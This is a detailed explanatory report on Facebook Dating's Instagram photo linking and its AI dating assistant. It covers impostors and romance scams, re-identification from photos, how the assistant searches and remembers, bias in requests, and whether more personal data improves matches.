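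- If she disconnects Instagram later, does the service forget what it has learned from it?

The question about baking matters because an accurate suggestion can still be unwelcome. Someone who follows accounts about an illness or a religion might not want that to influence who sees their profile. Removing the interest probably hides it from other users, but Meta hasn't said that removing it does anything more.

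### Whether linked photos make a profile more trustworthy

At the US launch, Sharp wrote that Facebook Dating would give people "a more authentic look at who someone is", and Meta opens the 2026 announcement with a similar appeal to authenticity. But connecting an account proves only that the person setting up the profile has access to it, not that they are the person in the photos.

An Instagram account is good evidence of identity when it would be hard to fake. Eight years of posts, with comments from friends and photos that other people have tagged, would take a long time to invent. A few photos copied to a dating profile provide almost none of that evidence, because the person looking at them can't see when Leila opened the account, who follows her or what her friends have written. Meta also doesn't say whether it labels the photos as coming from Instagram.

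Showing the grid gives the viewer more evidence that a person is real, since an impostor would find it harder to assemble many photos of the same person in different places than to find four. But if the username is hidden, the viewer can't open the account and look at the followers and comments. Hiding it protects Leila from strangers who might follow or message her on Instagram, but also makes it harder for anyone to check whether a profile belongs to an impostor. Meta can't easily protect users from both unwanted contact and impostors.

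A connected account also becomes less useful as a sign of honesty as more impostors get one, and it stops being useful if they can do so easily. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 percent of dating profiles are fake. If 60 percent of genuine users and 30 percent of impostors connect Instagram, about 2.6 percent of connected profiles are fake, roughly half the overall rate. If impostors learn that a connection makes them look honest and 90 percent of them get one, 7.3 percent of connected profiles are fake, which is higher than the overall rate.

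An impostor can easily get an Instagram account to connect to a dating profile. One way is to copy somebody's public photos to a new account. The photos look genuine because they show a real person's life, and the person who took them may never find out.

Taking over an existing account is harder but more convincing, because the account comes with its history and followers. In *Instagram hack impacted more than 20K users*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June 2026 that an attack had affected more than 20,000 users, whom Meta then notified. That is a tiny share of Instagram's users, and the report doesn't connect the attack with dating, but it shows that someone other than the owner may control an old account full of genuine photos.

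Scammers can now fill a profile with AI-generated images instead of stealing a real person's photos. A careful user could catch stolen photos by searching the web for copies. Image generators can produce many pictures of the same invented person in different settings, and a search for copies finds nothing because no original exists. Instagram already has enough accounts of this kind to need a policy on them. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Instagram will limit recommendations for AI-generated influencer profiles that don't disclose what they are. This makes those accounts harder to come across on Instagram, but it wouldn't by itself stop their owners from connecting them to Facebook Dating. Meta doesn't say whether an AI disclosure label would carry over to a dating profile.

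A fluent, friendly bio is also weak evidence of what a person is like, because users could have Meta's generative AI write it, according to Business Insider.

Honest users also edit what they show. *How Men Are Lying to Women Before the Very First Date* (Fike, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of men had reviewed, hidden or deleted old social media posts because of concerns about dating. "Lying" is too strong a word for deleting an embarrassing photo from college. Still, if many people edit their accounts before dating, an Instagram grid is closer to a long dating profile than to a neutral record of someone's life.

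### Romance scams and Meta's checks

In a romance scam, someone builds a relationship online to get money from the other person, often by inventing an emergency or recommending an investment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 17,900 complaints about romance and confidence scams in 2024, with reported losses of about $672 million. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, counted $1.14 billion in reported losses for 2023, with a median of $2,000 per person. Each agency counts the reports it receives, so the totals differ and leave out victims who never report. Neither total shows how many cases began on Facebook Dating.

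The Trade Commission's figures for 2022 are more relevant to Instagram. Of the people who reported losing money to a romance scam that year, 40 percent said contact began on social media and 19 percent said on a website or app. Many said the scammer soon moved the conversation to a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

These findings help explain some of Facebook Dating's rules. The service launched with a ban on payments, links and photos in messages, which made scams harder to carry out in the chat but doesn't apply once two people move to another app. If a match could see Leila's Instagram username, moving would take one tap, so hiding usernames may prevent some scams and some unwanted attention.

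However, the ban on photos also meant that a suspicious user couldn't ask a match for a new selfie in the chat, and had to rely on the profile or move to another app to check. If the ban still applies, the photos people bring from Instagram matter even more.

Meta's best-documented check is on users' ages. Meta's *Bringing Age Verification to Facebook Dating* (2022) announced two ways for people to prove they are adults when Meta suspects they are not. They can upload an identity document and choose how long Meta keeps it, or record a video selfie from which an outside company, Yoti, estimates their age. Meta says Yoti then deletes the selfie, but Mozilla notes that users have to take Meta's word for this.

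The check helps keep minors out but does little to stop impostors. A 45-year-old scammer using photos of a 30-year-old would pass, because both are adults. To catch him, Meta would have to compare his face with his profile photos. Tinder offers a check that does this using a selfie video, but it wouldn't stop a scammer who uses his own photos.

Meta didn't announce a new identity check in December, but it could use the Instagram connection for one without announcing it. Meta knows when someone opened an account, whether the password has just changed and whether other users have reported it. A two-day-old account with 40 photos and no followers should raise suspicion. The "integrity processes" in the system card might include such tests, but Meta hasn't said so. It also hasn't said that it treats profiles with a connected account as more trustworthy.

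### Being identified from reused photos

Leila's photos are real, so a stranger may be able to use them to find her even if she hides her username. If she has used the same picture on Instagram and on her employer's website, someone can save it from her dating profile, put it into an image search engine and get her full name. Since July 2025, Instagram has also let search engines show public photos from adults' professional accounts, which makes some of them easier to find.

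Face recognition can identify people even from photos they have never used before. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman compared photos from a dating site whose members used pseudonyms with public Facebook photos of people in the same city. Using software anyone could obtain, they identified about one in ten of the dating site's members. The technology has improved a great deal since then, and public websites now offer searches by face.

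Other details in a photo can matter as much as the face. A street sign, a work badge or a regular running route can show where Leila spends her time. Instagram photos are especially likely to contain such details, because people usually take them for friends who know where they live. The photos also often show other people, who haven't agreed to appear on a dating profile. KBY Technologies recommends leaving out photos that show other people, children or the user's home.

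The whole grid is riskier than a few photos because someone can combine details from different pictures. One may show a café, another the view from a window and a third a dog in a particular park. None shows Leila's address, but together they might narrow it down to a few streets.

Someone who already knows Leila doesn't need these techniques. In the card, Meta doesn't mention an Instagram rule like the one that excludes Facebook friends and people blocked on Facebook. A colleague who follows her on Instagram but isn't her Facebook friend could come across her dating profile and recognize the photos at once. So could a former partner whom she has blocked on Instagram but not on Facebook. Meta may have added such a rule since it last updated the card, but until it says so, blocking the person on Facebook too is safer.

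Using photos that have never appeared elsewhere would stop an ordinary image search from finding a match, but not a search by face. It would also mean giving up the convenience of the new Instagram step.

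## How the dating assistant searches, asks and remembers

More than 1 million people in the US and Canada use the dating assistant every day, according to the Meta announcement that WebWire reproduces. Facebook Dating as a whole has more than 6.5 million daily users in the US alone, according to a WinBuzzer figure that KBY Technologies repeats. These figures suggest that about 15 percent of Facebook Dating's daily users use the assistant, though the real share may be a little lower because only the first figure includes Canada.

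Meta doesn't explain what counts as using the assistant, which sends people suggestions as well as answering their requests. *We tried 4 AI matchmaking apps. We're still single* (Bradley and Chandonnet, 2026) describes almost weekly messages from it. If Meta counts opening one of those messages as use, some of the million users may never have typed a request.

The assistant suggests people, profile changes and date ideas, and according to Briefly, it also helps write messages. It doesn't play a character as companion chatbots do.

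### An easy request and a hard one

Meta's standard example, "Find me a Brooklyn girl in tech", still requires the software to make some decisions, but it is fairly easy because each part matches something people put on their profiles. At the US launch, profiles included a job title.

| Words in the request | Where a profile might have the answer | What the system still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
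| "girl" | Gender | That the user means an adult woman |
| "Brooklyn" | Location or hometown | Whether she has to live there or could have grown up there |
| "in tech" | Job title | Whether a designer at a bank or a recruiter at a software company counts |

Neha Kumar, the product manager, gave Business Insider a much harder example: "find someone that I could bring home to my parents". No profile field contains the answer, so the system has to guess what the user means or ask. One user may mean somebody who wants to get married, and another may mean somebody polite with a steady job.

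### From a request to a list of people

Meta has not published the assistant's design. Systems that search by request usually work in three steps, and the assistant probably does something similar:

1. A large language model interprets the request. It turns the Brooklyn example into search terms for gender, place and occupation, and it may write a short description for anything that fits no field.
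2. A search retrieves a manageable number of profiles, perhaps a few hundred out of millions. It can use filters, similarity of meaning or both.
3. A ranker puts those profiles in order, and the language model presents the top few in a reply.

Filters work well for the Brooklyn request because they are fast and predictable, and a user can understand why a profile appeared. But they can miss people whose profiles are incomplete. A filter for people in tech will exclude a software engineer who left the job field blank, even though she matches what the user wants.

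Searching by meaning can find people whom a filter would miss. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Sunday dinner at my grandmother's" should get an embedding close to that of "family matters to me", even though they share no important words. For the parents request, the system could write a description such as "family-minded, reliable, wants a serious relationship" and look for profiles with similar embeddings.

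The matchmaking method in *NBQ*, which keeps one text about each user and another about the partner they want, shows how to turn this closeness into a score. It compares one person's wishes with the other person's description:

fit = (1 + cosine) / 2

The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. If a man's wishes and a woman's description have a cosine of 0.6, her fit score for him is 0.8. If her wishes and his description have a cosine of 0, his fit score for her is 0.5. *NBQ* combines the two fit scores with the harmonic mean, which gives the pair a score of about 0.62.

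Scoring every pair this way would take too long, because a million users form about 500 billion pairs. *NBQ* first uses one quick database search to find pairs whose two fits average at least the required score, then applies the exact formula only to those. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so a pair with a lower average can't qualify. In tests with 100,000 artificial users, this was up to 22.9 times faster and found up to 98.9 percent of the right pairs.

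Kumar said of the assistant, "It's not pulling implied info." Global Dating Insights' *Facebook Dating Introduces AI Features For Growing Younger Audience* likewise reports that it uses what people have disclosed in their profiles and doesn't infer or mine hidden data. Kumar probably meant that the assistant doesn't guess things about candidates that they never wrote. That would be consistent with the parents request, where the assistant has to guess what the user means.

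Search by meaning makes that distinction harder to draw. A woman who mentions Sunday dinners may seem family-minded or interested in meeting a date's parents, but she has disclosed only the dinners. Meta doesn't say whether it would count such a conclusion as implied information.

The last step, ranking, can also change which profiles a user sees. If the ranker gives most weight to the chance of a like, a popular profile that fits the request loosely will rank above a less popular one that fits it well. Meta hasn't disclosed whether the assistant uses the ranking system behind ordinary browsing or a separate one, or what happens when a request contradicts the user's saved preferences for age or distance.

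### Why the results may not fit

Early users complained that Facebook suggested people who lived too far away. Daily Dot quotes a Reddit user who got suggestions "a state or two away". Chandonnet had the same problem and wrote that "the matches never seemed to fit the searches". Chandonnet's example search was for a man in Park Slope, Brooklyn, who earns over $100,000 and likes reading and old movies.

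Two complaints are weak evidence, and Chandonnet tried the assistant only weeks after its launch, so Meta may have improved it since. But detailed requests are hard for any service to meet, because each added condition leaves fewer people who match.

For example, imagine that 10,000 women in Brooklyn use Facebook Dating and are in the right age range. If 5 percent work in tech, there are 500. If only 40 percent of those have filled in their job, a filter can find 200. Now add Kumar's other example, a Brooklyn girl who loves live music, cats and museums. If 20 percent mention live music, 15 percent mention cats and 10 percent mention museums, and these interests are unrelated, the expected number who mention all three is

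200 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.6

A strict search will therefore most likely find nobody. The service can then return an empty list or relax a condition. Relaxing "museums" does little harm, but relaxing "Brooklyn" may produce someone who lives too far away to meet. A good assistant would tell the user which condition it had relaxed and offer a choice.

Jess Carbino, a former sociologist for Tinder and Bumble, told Paoli that custom search is a shift from demographic filters to personal preferences. That helps when enough people have written about the preference. Avigail Lev, a psychologist and dating coach, doubted that search would cure swipe fatigue, which she blames on endless browsing without meaningful follow-through. Bradley's experience fits her view. After trying four AI matchmakers, Bradley still felt burned out and found that messaging a bot instead of swiping made little difference.

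### Tests of matching by language models

Researchers have tested more ambitious uses of language models than search. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) have models simulate two people interacting before judging their compatibility. The idea is that a relationship depends on how people respond at critical moments, which comparing profiles can't show. Such a system might simulate an argument about money, for instance, to see how each person reacts.

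The researchers tested the method on speed-dating data, to see whether it could predict initial attraction, and on divorce data. They also proved that its matches approach the best stable matching as the models' behavior gets closer to real people's, but the proof doesn't show that today's models are close enough. If a model has only a woman's short bio, its simulation of how she would act in an argument is mostly guesswork.

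*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) uses language models to simulate daters. In each validation run, 10 simulated men and 10 simulated women scored everyone of the opposite gender, for a total of 200 evaluations. Each evaluation included an overall desirability score and six scores for particular qualities. The researchers repeated this with five random starting points and three language models, and compared the results with a version that had no instructions about what men and women typically look for.

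They then built a marriage market with 50 people on each side and compared three ways of choosing whom to approach:

- anyone eligible, at random
- the person who would be the biggest improvement on the current situation
- the person with the best combination of improvement and estimated chance of saying yes.

The third method uses earlier proposals to learn who is likely to accept. The results suggest that this learning brings an incremental benefit, which is consistent with the advantage of reciprocal recommendation in other simulations. But all the participants are artificial, and their preferences come partly from their instructions. The experiment can therefore compare ways of organizing a market but can't show that a language model can predict whom a real person will like.

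Neither test involved Facebook's assistant. Meta has published no figures on how often its suggestions lead to a like, a conversation or a date, so the assistant's million daily users are evidence that people try it, but not that it works.

### Advice on profiles and messages

When Meta launched the assistant, it promised that the tool could help users "level up" their profile. Meta gave no details, but a language model can read a bio, point out what is vague and suggest a new version. For example, it might suggest that a man who writes "I like music" name the last concert he went to.

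Specific details in a profile help readers and may also help the assistant find it. A bio that says "Front-end developer, Brooklyn, two cats" matches requests that "ask me anything" does not. If many people search by request, bios become partly text for software to search, and people who write little become harder to find.

If a model writes the new version, it may add an interest the user doesn't have or make thousands of bios sound alike. Amber Lee, a matchmaker, told Paoli that AI-polished profiles are likely to put off younger users, who want authentic connections.

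People also feel differently about using AI than about receiving its output. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love how they would feel about having an AI agent chat with matches for them, and about hearing from someone else's agent. About 41 percent were more favorable to sending messages through an agent than to receiving them, while only 2 percent were more favorable to receiving them.

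The researchers then used the answers to estimate that in only 4 to 13 percent of random pairings would one person use an agent and the other be willing to engage with it. They also estimated that about two-thirds of would-be users would drop out if the platform limited agents to people willing to deal with other people's.

Facebook's assistant helps a user write a message, but Meta hasn't announced that it will hold conversations for them, so the survey describes a feature that does more than the current product. The respondents had only seen pictures of that feature, and about nine in ten answered in Russian, so American users may react differently. Still, Leshchikova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted profiles less if they suspected AI had written them. A user who gets help from the assistant may want to keep the result close to their own words.

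### Quizzes

Meta hasn't published any of the questions in its lifestyle and relationship quizzes or explained whether everyone gets the same ones.

The choice of questions matters because people won't answer many. *NBQ* proposes choosing each question based on the answers so far. A language model first creates a pool of questions, and the system estimates how much the answer to each would reveal about the answers to the others. For example, a person's description of their ideal weekend also reveals something about who they like to be with and whether they like being outdoors.

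A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each question counts 1 for itself, plus its overlap with the other two:

| Question | Overlap with "weekend" | Overlap with "company" | Overlap with "outdoors" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your ideal weekend? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Who do you like to be with? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Do you like being outdoors? | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |

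The system asks the weekend question because it has the highest total. If the answer reveals as much as expected, the system then subtracts what it has learned, which by *NBQ*'s formula lowers the company question from 1.6 to 0.65 and the outdoors question from 1.5 to 0.74. The outdoors question now comes next, although it started last, because the weekend answer covered less of it than of the company question.

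The researchers tested this on 100 simulated people looking for a partner, each with a script of personal information that the interviewer couldn't see. After a fixed number of questions, they measured how many facts about the person could be correctly inferred from the conversation.

| Way of choosing questions | Men, after 3 questions | Men, after 5 questions | Women, after 3 questions | Women, after 5 questions |
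|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NBQ* | 70% | 85% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-5 with instructions | 62% | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| Random choice from the pool | 60% | 74% | 62% | 74% |

GPT-5 did hardly better than random choice after three questions, so a capable language model doesn't automatically interview well. *NBQ*'s advantage is substantial but may be smaller with real people, because the artificial respondents didn't get bored and had no reason to make themselves look good. The test also measured knowledge of the person, not whether that knowledge helped find them a better partner.

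If Leila has said in a lifestyle quiz that she wants to marry and have children, the assistant can better interpret her request for someone to bring home to her parents. But to find that person, it also needs information about what the candidates want.

Meta hasn't said whether other people's searches can use Leila's quiz answers. If they can, her answer about marriage might lead the assistant to suggest her to a man who asks for someone serious, even though the answer isn't on her profile. That could be useful to both of them, but she may think she is talking to the assistant in private. If the answers guide only her own searches, they are more private but less useful. Kumar's 2025 description of the assistant as a search of profile information suggests that other people's searches don't use her answers, but Meta introduced the quizzes more than a year later.

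### Voice

Once voice conversations arrive, people may give longer answers, because talking is usually easier than typing. Leila might type "someone funny", but in conversation she might describe how her brother makes everyone laugh at family dinners and how her last boyfriend never did. The longer answer gives a language model much more information about what she wants. It also includes remarks she might have deleted if she had seen them in writing, as well as information about two other people.

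Speech can also introduce errors. If the system mistakes her "fifteen miles" for "fifty", it searches an area about 11 times as large. A written summary after the conversation would let her catch the mistake. Meta hasn't described one, although the memory page may serve the same purpose if it shows what the assistant took from a spoken chat.

### What the assistant remembers

A chatbot without memory starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones. In software with long-term memory, a model usually picks out statements that seem worth keeping, such as "wants children" or "allergic to cats", and saves them as short notes. In the next conversation, the software adds the relevant notes to the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model itself.

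Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) described a memory feature that let Meta AI, the company's general assistant, remember certain details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta hasn't said whether the dating assistant uses the same system, or whether the two assistants share any remembered details.

Memory saves people from repeating themselves. If Leila has said that she doesn't drink, the assistant can suggest a climbing gym for a first date instead of a bar. It is hard to know which statements to keep, for how long, and how strictly to apply them.

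Some preferences go out of date. In March, Leila tells the assistant that she wants to meet only people within five miles, because she has no car. She buys one in June and forgets the conversation, but the assistant doesn't. A common remedy is to let old notes count for less:

weight = 0.5^(age of the note / half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a year-old note has a quarter of its original weight. That suits a preference about distance, but her wish for children would fade just as fast unless the system treats lasting and temporary preferences differently.

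The assistant may also treat a passing remark as a lasting rule. Suppose Leila writes "no more lawyers, please" after a bad date, and the assistant saves a note to exclude lawyers. She probably won't notice the effect, because nothing on the screen shows which people have been left out. The harm depends on how the system uses the note. A filter would remove every lawyer, while a 20 percent score reduction would lower a lawyer from 0.30 to 0.24, still ahead of someone at 0.20.

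People sometimes ask for one kind of match and like another. Leila asks for someone outdoorsy, but 15 of her last 20 likes went to men whose profiles are mostly about books and films. The assistant could follow her request, follow her likes, or point out the difference and ask which she prefers. Following her likes may produce more matches, but she could be trying to change a pattern that has made her unhappy. Asking seems best, as long as the assistant doesn't do it too often.

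Two of the other matchmaking apps that Bradley and Chandonnet tried, Amata and Sitch, ask users why they turned somebody down. A reason is more informative than a pass because it can separate, for example, "too far away" from "not attractive". But people don't always want to give the real reason. Chandonnet didn't want to tell Amata about rejecting a man for his taste in music. If users give a polite excuse instead, an assistant with a memory would save it as a preference.

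The memory page in Dating Settings lets users review or change what the assistant remembers. This is the best available remedy for all of these mistakes, if people open the page. But seeing the notes may not be enough. Leila can't judge the effect of a harmless-looking note like "Prefers quiet men" unless she knows whether it works as a filter. KBY Technologies recommends reading the page and deleting anything wrong. It also advises people to treat the assistant like "a stranger's notebook" and not to give it their address or workplace.

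### Whether memories affect ordinary browsing

Meta hasn't said whether memories or quiz answers affect which profiles people see when they aren't using the assistant. KBY Technologies also points this out, and adds that Meta doesn't say how long it keeps memories or whether quiz answers become part of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether conversations with the assistant affect suggestions. Meta doesn't list them among the signals in the system card, but it wrote the card before the assistant existed. Meta explains in the card's introduction that suggestions depend on information a user has "added to or shared with Dating", and a chat with the assistant would fit that description. In December, Meta also attributed the "richer understanding" of users to Facebook Dating as a whole, not just to the assistant.

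People need to be more careful about what they tell the assistant if its notes also feed the main ranking. Leila's remark about lawyers would then affect the profiles she sees in ordinary browsing too. If the notes affect only the assistant, she can avoid the effects of a bad one by browsing the ordinary way. She could test this by telling the assistant about a strong new preference and watching whether the profiles in ordinary browsing change. The result wouldn't prove much, since the order also changes as she likes and passes on people.

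### Requests about race, religion, disability and body type

Users can type any request to the assistant, including "no Black women" or "nobody disabled". Traditional filters limit users to the options a company offers. With a text box, the company has to decide what the assistant will do with each request.

The four characteristics raise different problems, partly because of what profiles contain:

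| Characteristic | Information the system might use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | A profile field at the US launch | Some people need a partner of their faith, and others use religion to exclude an ethnic group |
| Race | Possibly a bio or photos; Meta documents no field | Without a statement from the person, the system would have to guess |
| Disability | A bio, if the person mentions it | Excluding disabled people penalizes those who are open about it |
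| Body type | Height, which is a preference setting; otherwise a bio or photos | Judging weight from a photo is unreliable and intrusive |

Taken literally, Kumar's statement about implied information would mean the assistant can't guess anyone's race or weight from a photo. Meta hasn't confirmed this. Neither of Meta's announcements about the assistant lists requests it refuses or includes any test of its results for different groups. Bradley and Chandonnet's account doesn't cover such requests either.

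Blocking certain words wouldn't solve the problem. "No Asians" and "I'm Korean and hope to meet another Korean" both select by ethnicity, but most people would judge them differently. A user can also avoid a blocked word by asking for graduates of particular colleges or residents of particular neighborhoods. And the word "Deaf" can be used to exclude Deaf people or by a Deaf man looking for a Deaf partner.

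A request for someone the user's parents would approve of can introduce bias even if the user doesn't intend it. If the user doesn't explain what the parents want, a model might select for a certain religion, class or ethnicity because its training texts often connect these with parental approval. The user would see only a list of people and might never learn that these traits had affected it.

There is evidence of this kind of bias in other recommendations. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found significant differences in the products that models recommended for different demographic groups. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested image-reading models on 19 job scenarios with racial stereotypes. Phi-3.5 showed significant racial bias in 8 of them, DeepSeek in 5, Molmo in 4 and Qwen2 in 2. In nearly all of these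 cases, the bias followed the stereotype.

The studies covered shopping and jobs rather than dating, and newer models have replaced the ones in the second study. The spread from 2 to 8 still shows that results for one model don't carry over to another. Meta would have to test the model it uses and retest it after each change.

Bias in dating also comes from users. In *Black/White Dating Online* (2014), Gerald Mendelsohn and colleagues analyzed the profiles and messages of more than a million people on a US dating site. Over 80 percent of the contacts white users started were with other white users, and 3 percent were with Black users. Black users were about ten times as likely to contact white users as white users were to contact Black users.

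A ranking system can spread such preferences to people who don't share them. Suppose men like a white woman's profile 20 percent of the time. Three quarters of them like a Black woman's profile just as often, but the rest never like a Black woman's profile, so her overall rate is 15 percent. Because Meta ranks profiles partly by how often other people like them, a man with no racial preference could see the white woman first, even though he is equally likely to like either. Meta may correct for this, but it doesn't mention a correction in the card.

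The Dutch dating app Breeze ran into this problem. The company suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged people who weren't white, and took the question to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In September 2023, the Institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. The decision applied to the algorithm and left users free to decide whom they liked.

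Most people agree that users may choose partners as they wish. Nobody owes a stranger a date, and a Muslim woman who intends to marry another Muslim has good reason to say so. Refusing her request would waste her time and that of the men she turns down. It would also hurt minority users most, because they have the fewest suitable matches. An assistant that refuses a racial preference doesn't remove it, since the user can still reject the same profiles one by one.

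Jevan Hutson and colleagues argue in *Debiasing Desire* (2018) that dating platforms help to shape these preferences as well as serve them. Someone who rejects profiles one by one still sees each person and may make an exception, but a race filter removes that chance and makes race seem like a normal way to sort people. Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, removed its ethnicity filter in 2020.

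The argument from free choice is strongest for a user's own list and for facts candidates have chosen to state. It doesn't justify a company guessing someone's race from a photo, adding a racial preference the user never expressed, or letting one user's preference lower a person's place on everybody else's list. Memory adds the risk that a request someone made once, perhaps as a joke, becomes a permanent note.

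Outsiders could test for some of this by setting up pairs of accounts that differ only in the user's apparent race, sending the parents request from each and comparing the suggestions. With enough pairs, a consistent difference would show that the suggestions were based on assumptions about whom people of each race should date. Meta could run the same test more easily, without creating fake profiles that real people might see.

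## Whether more personal information produces better matches

Meta expects the Instagram photos, suggested interests, quizzes and memory to lead to better matches, but it hasn't published evidence that they do. Psychologists have had some success using personal information to predict who will be popular, but almost none predicting which two strangers will be especially drawn to each other.

### What "better" could mean

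A service could call its matches better because they lead to more likes, conversations, in-person dates or lasting relationships. Meta lists the predictions behind its ranking in the system card, and they cover only likes and conversations.

| Outcome | Does Meta list it as a prediction? | Figures in the 2025 and 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| More likes | Yes | None |
| More conversations | Yes, as exchanging messages | None, only a rise in matches |
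| More dates in person | No | None |
| Lasting relationships | No | None |

A match comes after a like but before a conversation, and matched people may never write to each other. Meta may ask users about dates and relationships in private surveys, but it hasn't published any results.

One outcome can improve while the next declines, as in the simulated market where ranking by likes led to fewer matches. The gap was wider when Sekiya and colleagues ran the comparison on data from CoupLink. A company that measured success by likes would have chosen a ranking that produced only a third as many matches.

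The same can happen between matches and conversations. CoupLink's extremely popular 0.1 percent received 4.6 percent of all recommendations in the Tokyo region, largely because they returned likes unusually often. After a match, however, they exchanged messages only about a third as often as other people did. (Sekiya and colleagues call a mutual like a "date", so their results on dates are about matches, not meetings.)

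A match count can also be misleading about the outcome most people care about, which is meeting someone they like. Suppose Leila meets her future husband through her third match and leaves the service. Nora has 60 matches and never meets anyone she likes, but she adds 20 times as many matches to the total as Leila.

### Meta's claim about richer profiles

In its December announcement, reproduced on WebWire, Meta writes that "richer profiles get more views and better outcomes". It gives no figures and doesn't say which outcomes it means. The statement could easily be true even if the extra photos and interests made no difference, because people who are keen to meet someone probably fill in more of their profile and also use the service more.

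In an invented example with 1,000 users, keen users get four matches a month and casual users get one, whatever is on their profiles.

| | Richer profile | Sparse profile |
|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 400 | 100 |
| Casual users | 100 | 400 |
| Average matches a month | 3.4 | 1.6 |

People with richer profiles get more than twice as many matches, but adding to a profile has no effect on how many matches a person gets. A casual user who added six photos would still get one match a month.

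Another problem with the part about views is that Meta controls who gets them. According to the system card, the system filters out some profiles for being incomplete. A fuller profile may therefore get more views because Meta shows it to more people, even if those people like it no better.

Views are also limited. If 100 profiles split 1,000 views a day equally, each gets 10. Suppose half the users add Instagram photos and now get 12 views each, which leaves 8 for each of the others. A comparison of the two groups would show that profiles with the photos get 50 percent more views. But once the other half add photos too, everyone is back to 10. Meta now shows newcomers the Instagram step during setup, so something like this could happen on Facebook Dating. The extra information would then help only if it led people to choose better.

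A randomized trial could settle the question. Meta would pick cities at random, give new users there the Instagram and interests steps, and keep the old setup everywhere else. Keen and casual users would then be about equally common in both groups. If Meta assigned individuals instead, one group could gain views at the other's expense, as in the example. Sekiya and colleagues compared whole regions to avoid much the same problem.

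Meta would have to count every newcomer in the chosen cities, including those who skipped the Instagram step. Counting only the people who connected an account would again select for keen users. Meta could measure conversations after a month and ask people about dates and relationships after six months or a year.

Detecting a change in the later outcomes takes far more people because those outcomes are rarer. Suppose 30 percent of newcomers normally have a conversation within a month, and the new steps raise this to 33 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, Meta would need about 3,800 people in each group. Now suppose 2 percent are normally in a relationship with someone from the service after six months, and the new steps raise this to 2.2 percent. That is also a 10 percent relative increase, but detecting it would take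 about 81,000 people in each group. Both trials would need more people if Meta assigned cities instead of individuals. Few researchers could afford such a trial, but a service with millions of daily users could run one.

### The rise in young adults' matches

Meta's other published claim, from September 2025, is that matches among young adults, whom it defines as people aged 18 to 29, had risen 10 percent in a year. The claim appeared in the post that introduced the dating assistant and Meet Cute, so the rise came before either feature. It therefore isn't evidence that the assistant improves matching, or that the quizzes and memory Meta announced more than a year later do.

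The rise in total matches may not mean that the typical young user was doing better. If 100,000 people have 10 matches each one year and 110,000 people have 10 each the next, the total rises 10 percent but the number per person stays the same. Meta wrote that hundreds of thousands of young adults in the US and Canada were creating profiles every month, but didn't say how many had been doing so a year earlier.

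Meet Cute will make later match figures even harder to interpret. It creates matches automatically and can add one a week, even for a user who never likes anybody. Unless Meta excludes these, a rise in matches since September 2025 could just reflect the new feature.

No trial can now explain the rise in the year before the assistant existed. But Meta released the assistant gradually, so it could have tested its effect by choosing the first cities at random and comparing matches and conversations per user there with those in cities that didn't have it yet. Meta could still test the latest features by dividing cities at random into four groups, which would get the assistant with quizzes, with memory, with both or with neither.

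Such a trial should count all of a user's conversations, including those with people found by ordinary browsing. Otherwise the assistant could appear to succeed just by taking over conversations that would have happened anyway. There could also be a placebo effect, since Leila may give a man more of a chance if the assistant tells her he is a great fit. To check for this, Meta could have the assistant introduce people equally warmly in every group, but use quiz answers to choose them in only some groups.

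### Predicting who is popular and who suits whom

Dating companies promised scientific matchmaking long before they had chatbots. Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for the industry's claims in *Online Dating*. They concluded that dating sites give people an advantage by introducing them to potential partners they would never otherwise meet, but found no compelling evidence that matching algorithms led to better romantic outcomes than other ways of pairing people.

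The researchers also described a trial that would randomly assign single people either to use a matching service or to look for a partner offline however they liked. They knew of no one who had run one. Such a trial would not show whether extra information helps, because it compares using a service with not using it. Testing that would require both groups to use the same service, with extra information for only one group.

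Finkel and colleagues thought that some sites could improve their users' chances by keeping out people who are likely to be poor partners for anyone. This is easier than working out who suits whom, and the distinction is central to Meta's claim.

Suppose people at a speed-dating event rate how much they desire each person they meet, from 1 to 9, and the average rating is 5. Leila is choosy and gives an average of 4. Omar is popular and gets an average of 6. From this alone, one would expect her to give him

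5 − 1 + 1 = 5

She gives Omar an 8, which is 3 points above the 5 that her choosiness and his popularity would predict. Those 3 points are her particular desire for him. A service that knows only who is popular can predict the 5 but not the 8.

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested whether a computer could predict all three parts. It used data from 163 students who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 who did so in 2007. A week or two before the event, each student spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, well-being, traits and what they wanted in a partner. They then had four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex and rated each one.

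The researchers analyzed the answers with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees. It can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as a trait that appeals only to people with low self-esteem. The researchers gave the models 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second.

| What the models tried to predict | Share of the differences they explained |
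|---|---|
| How much a person desired others in general | 4 to 18 percent |
| How much others desired a person in general | 7 to 27 percent |
| How much a person desired someone in particular | About zero |

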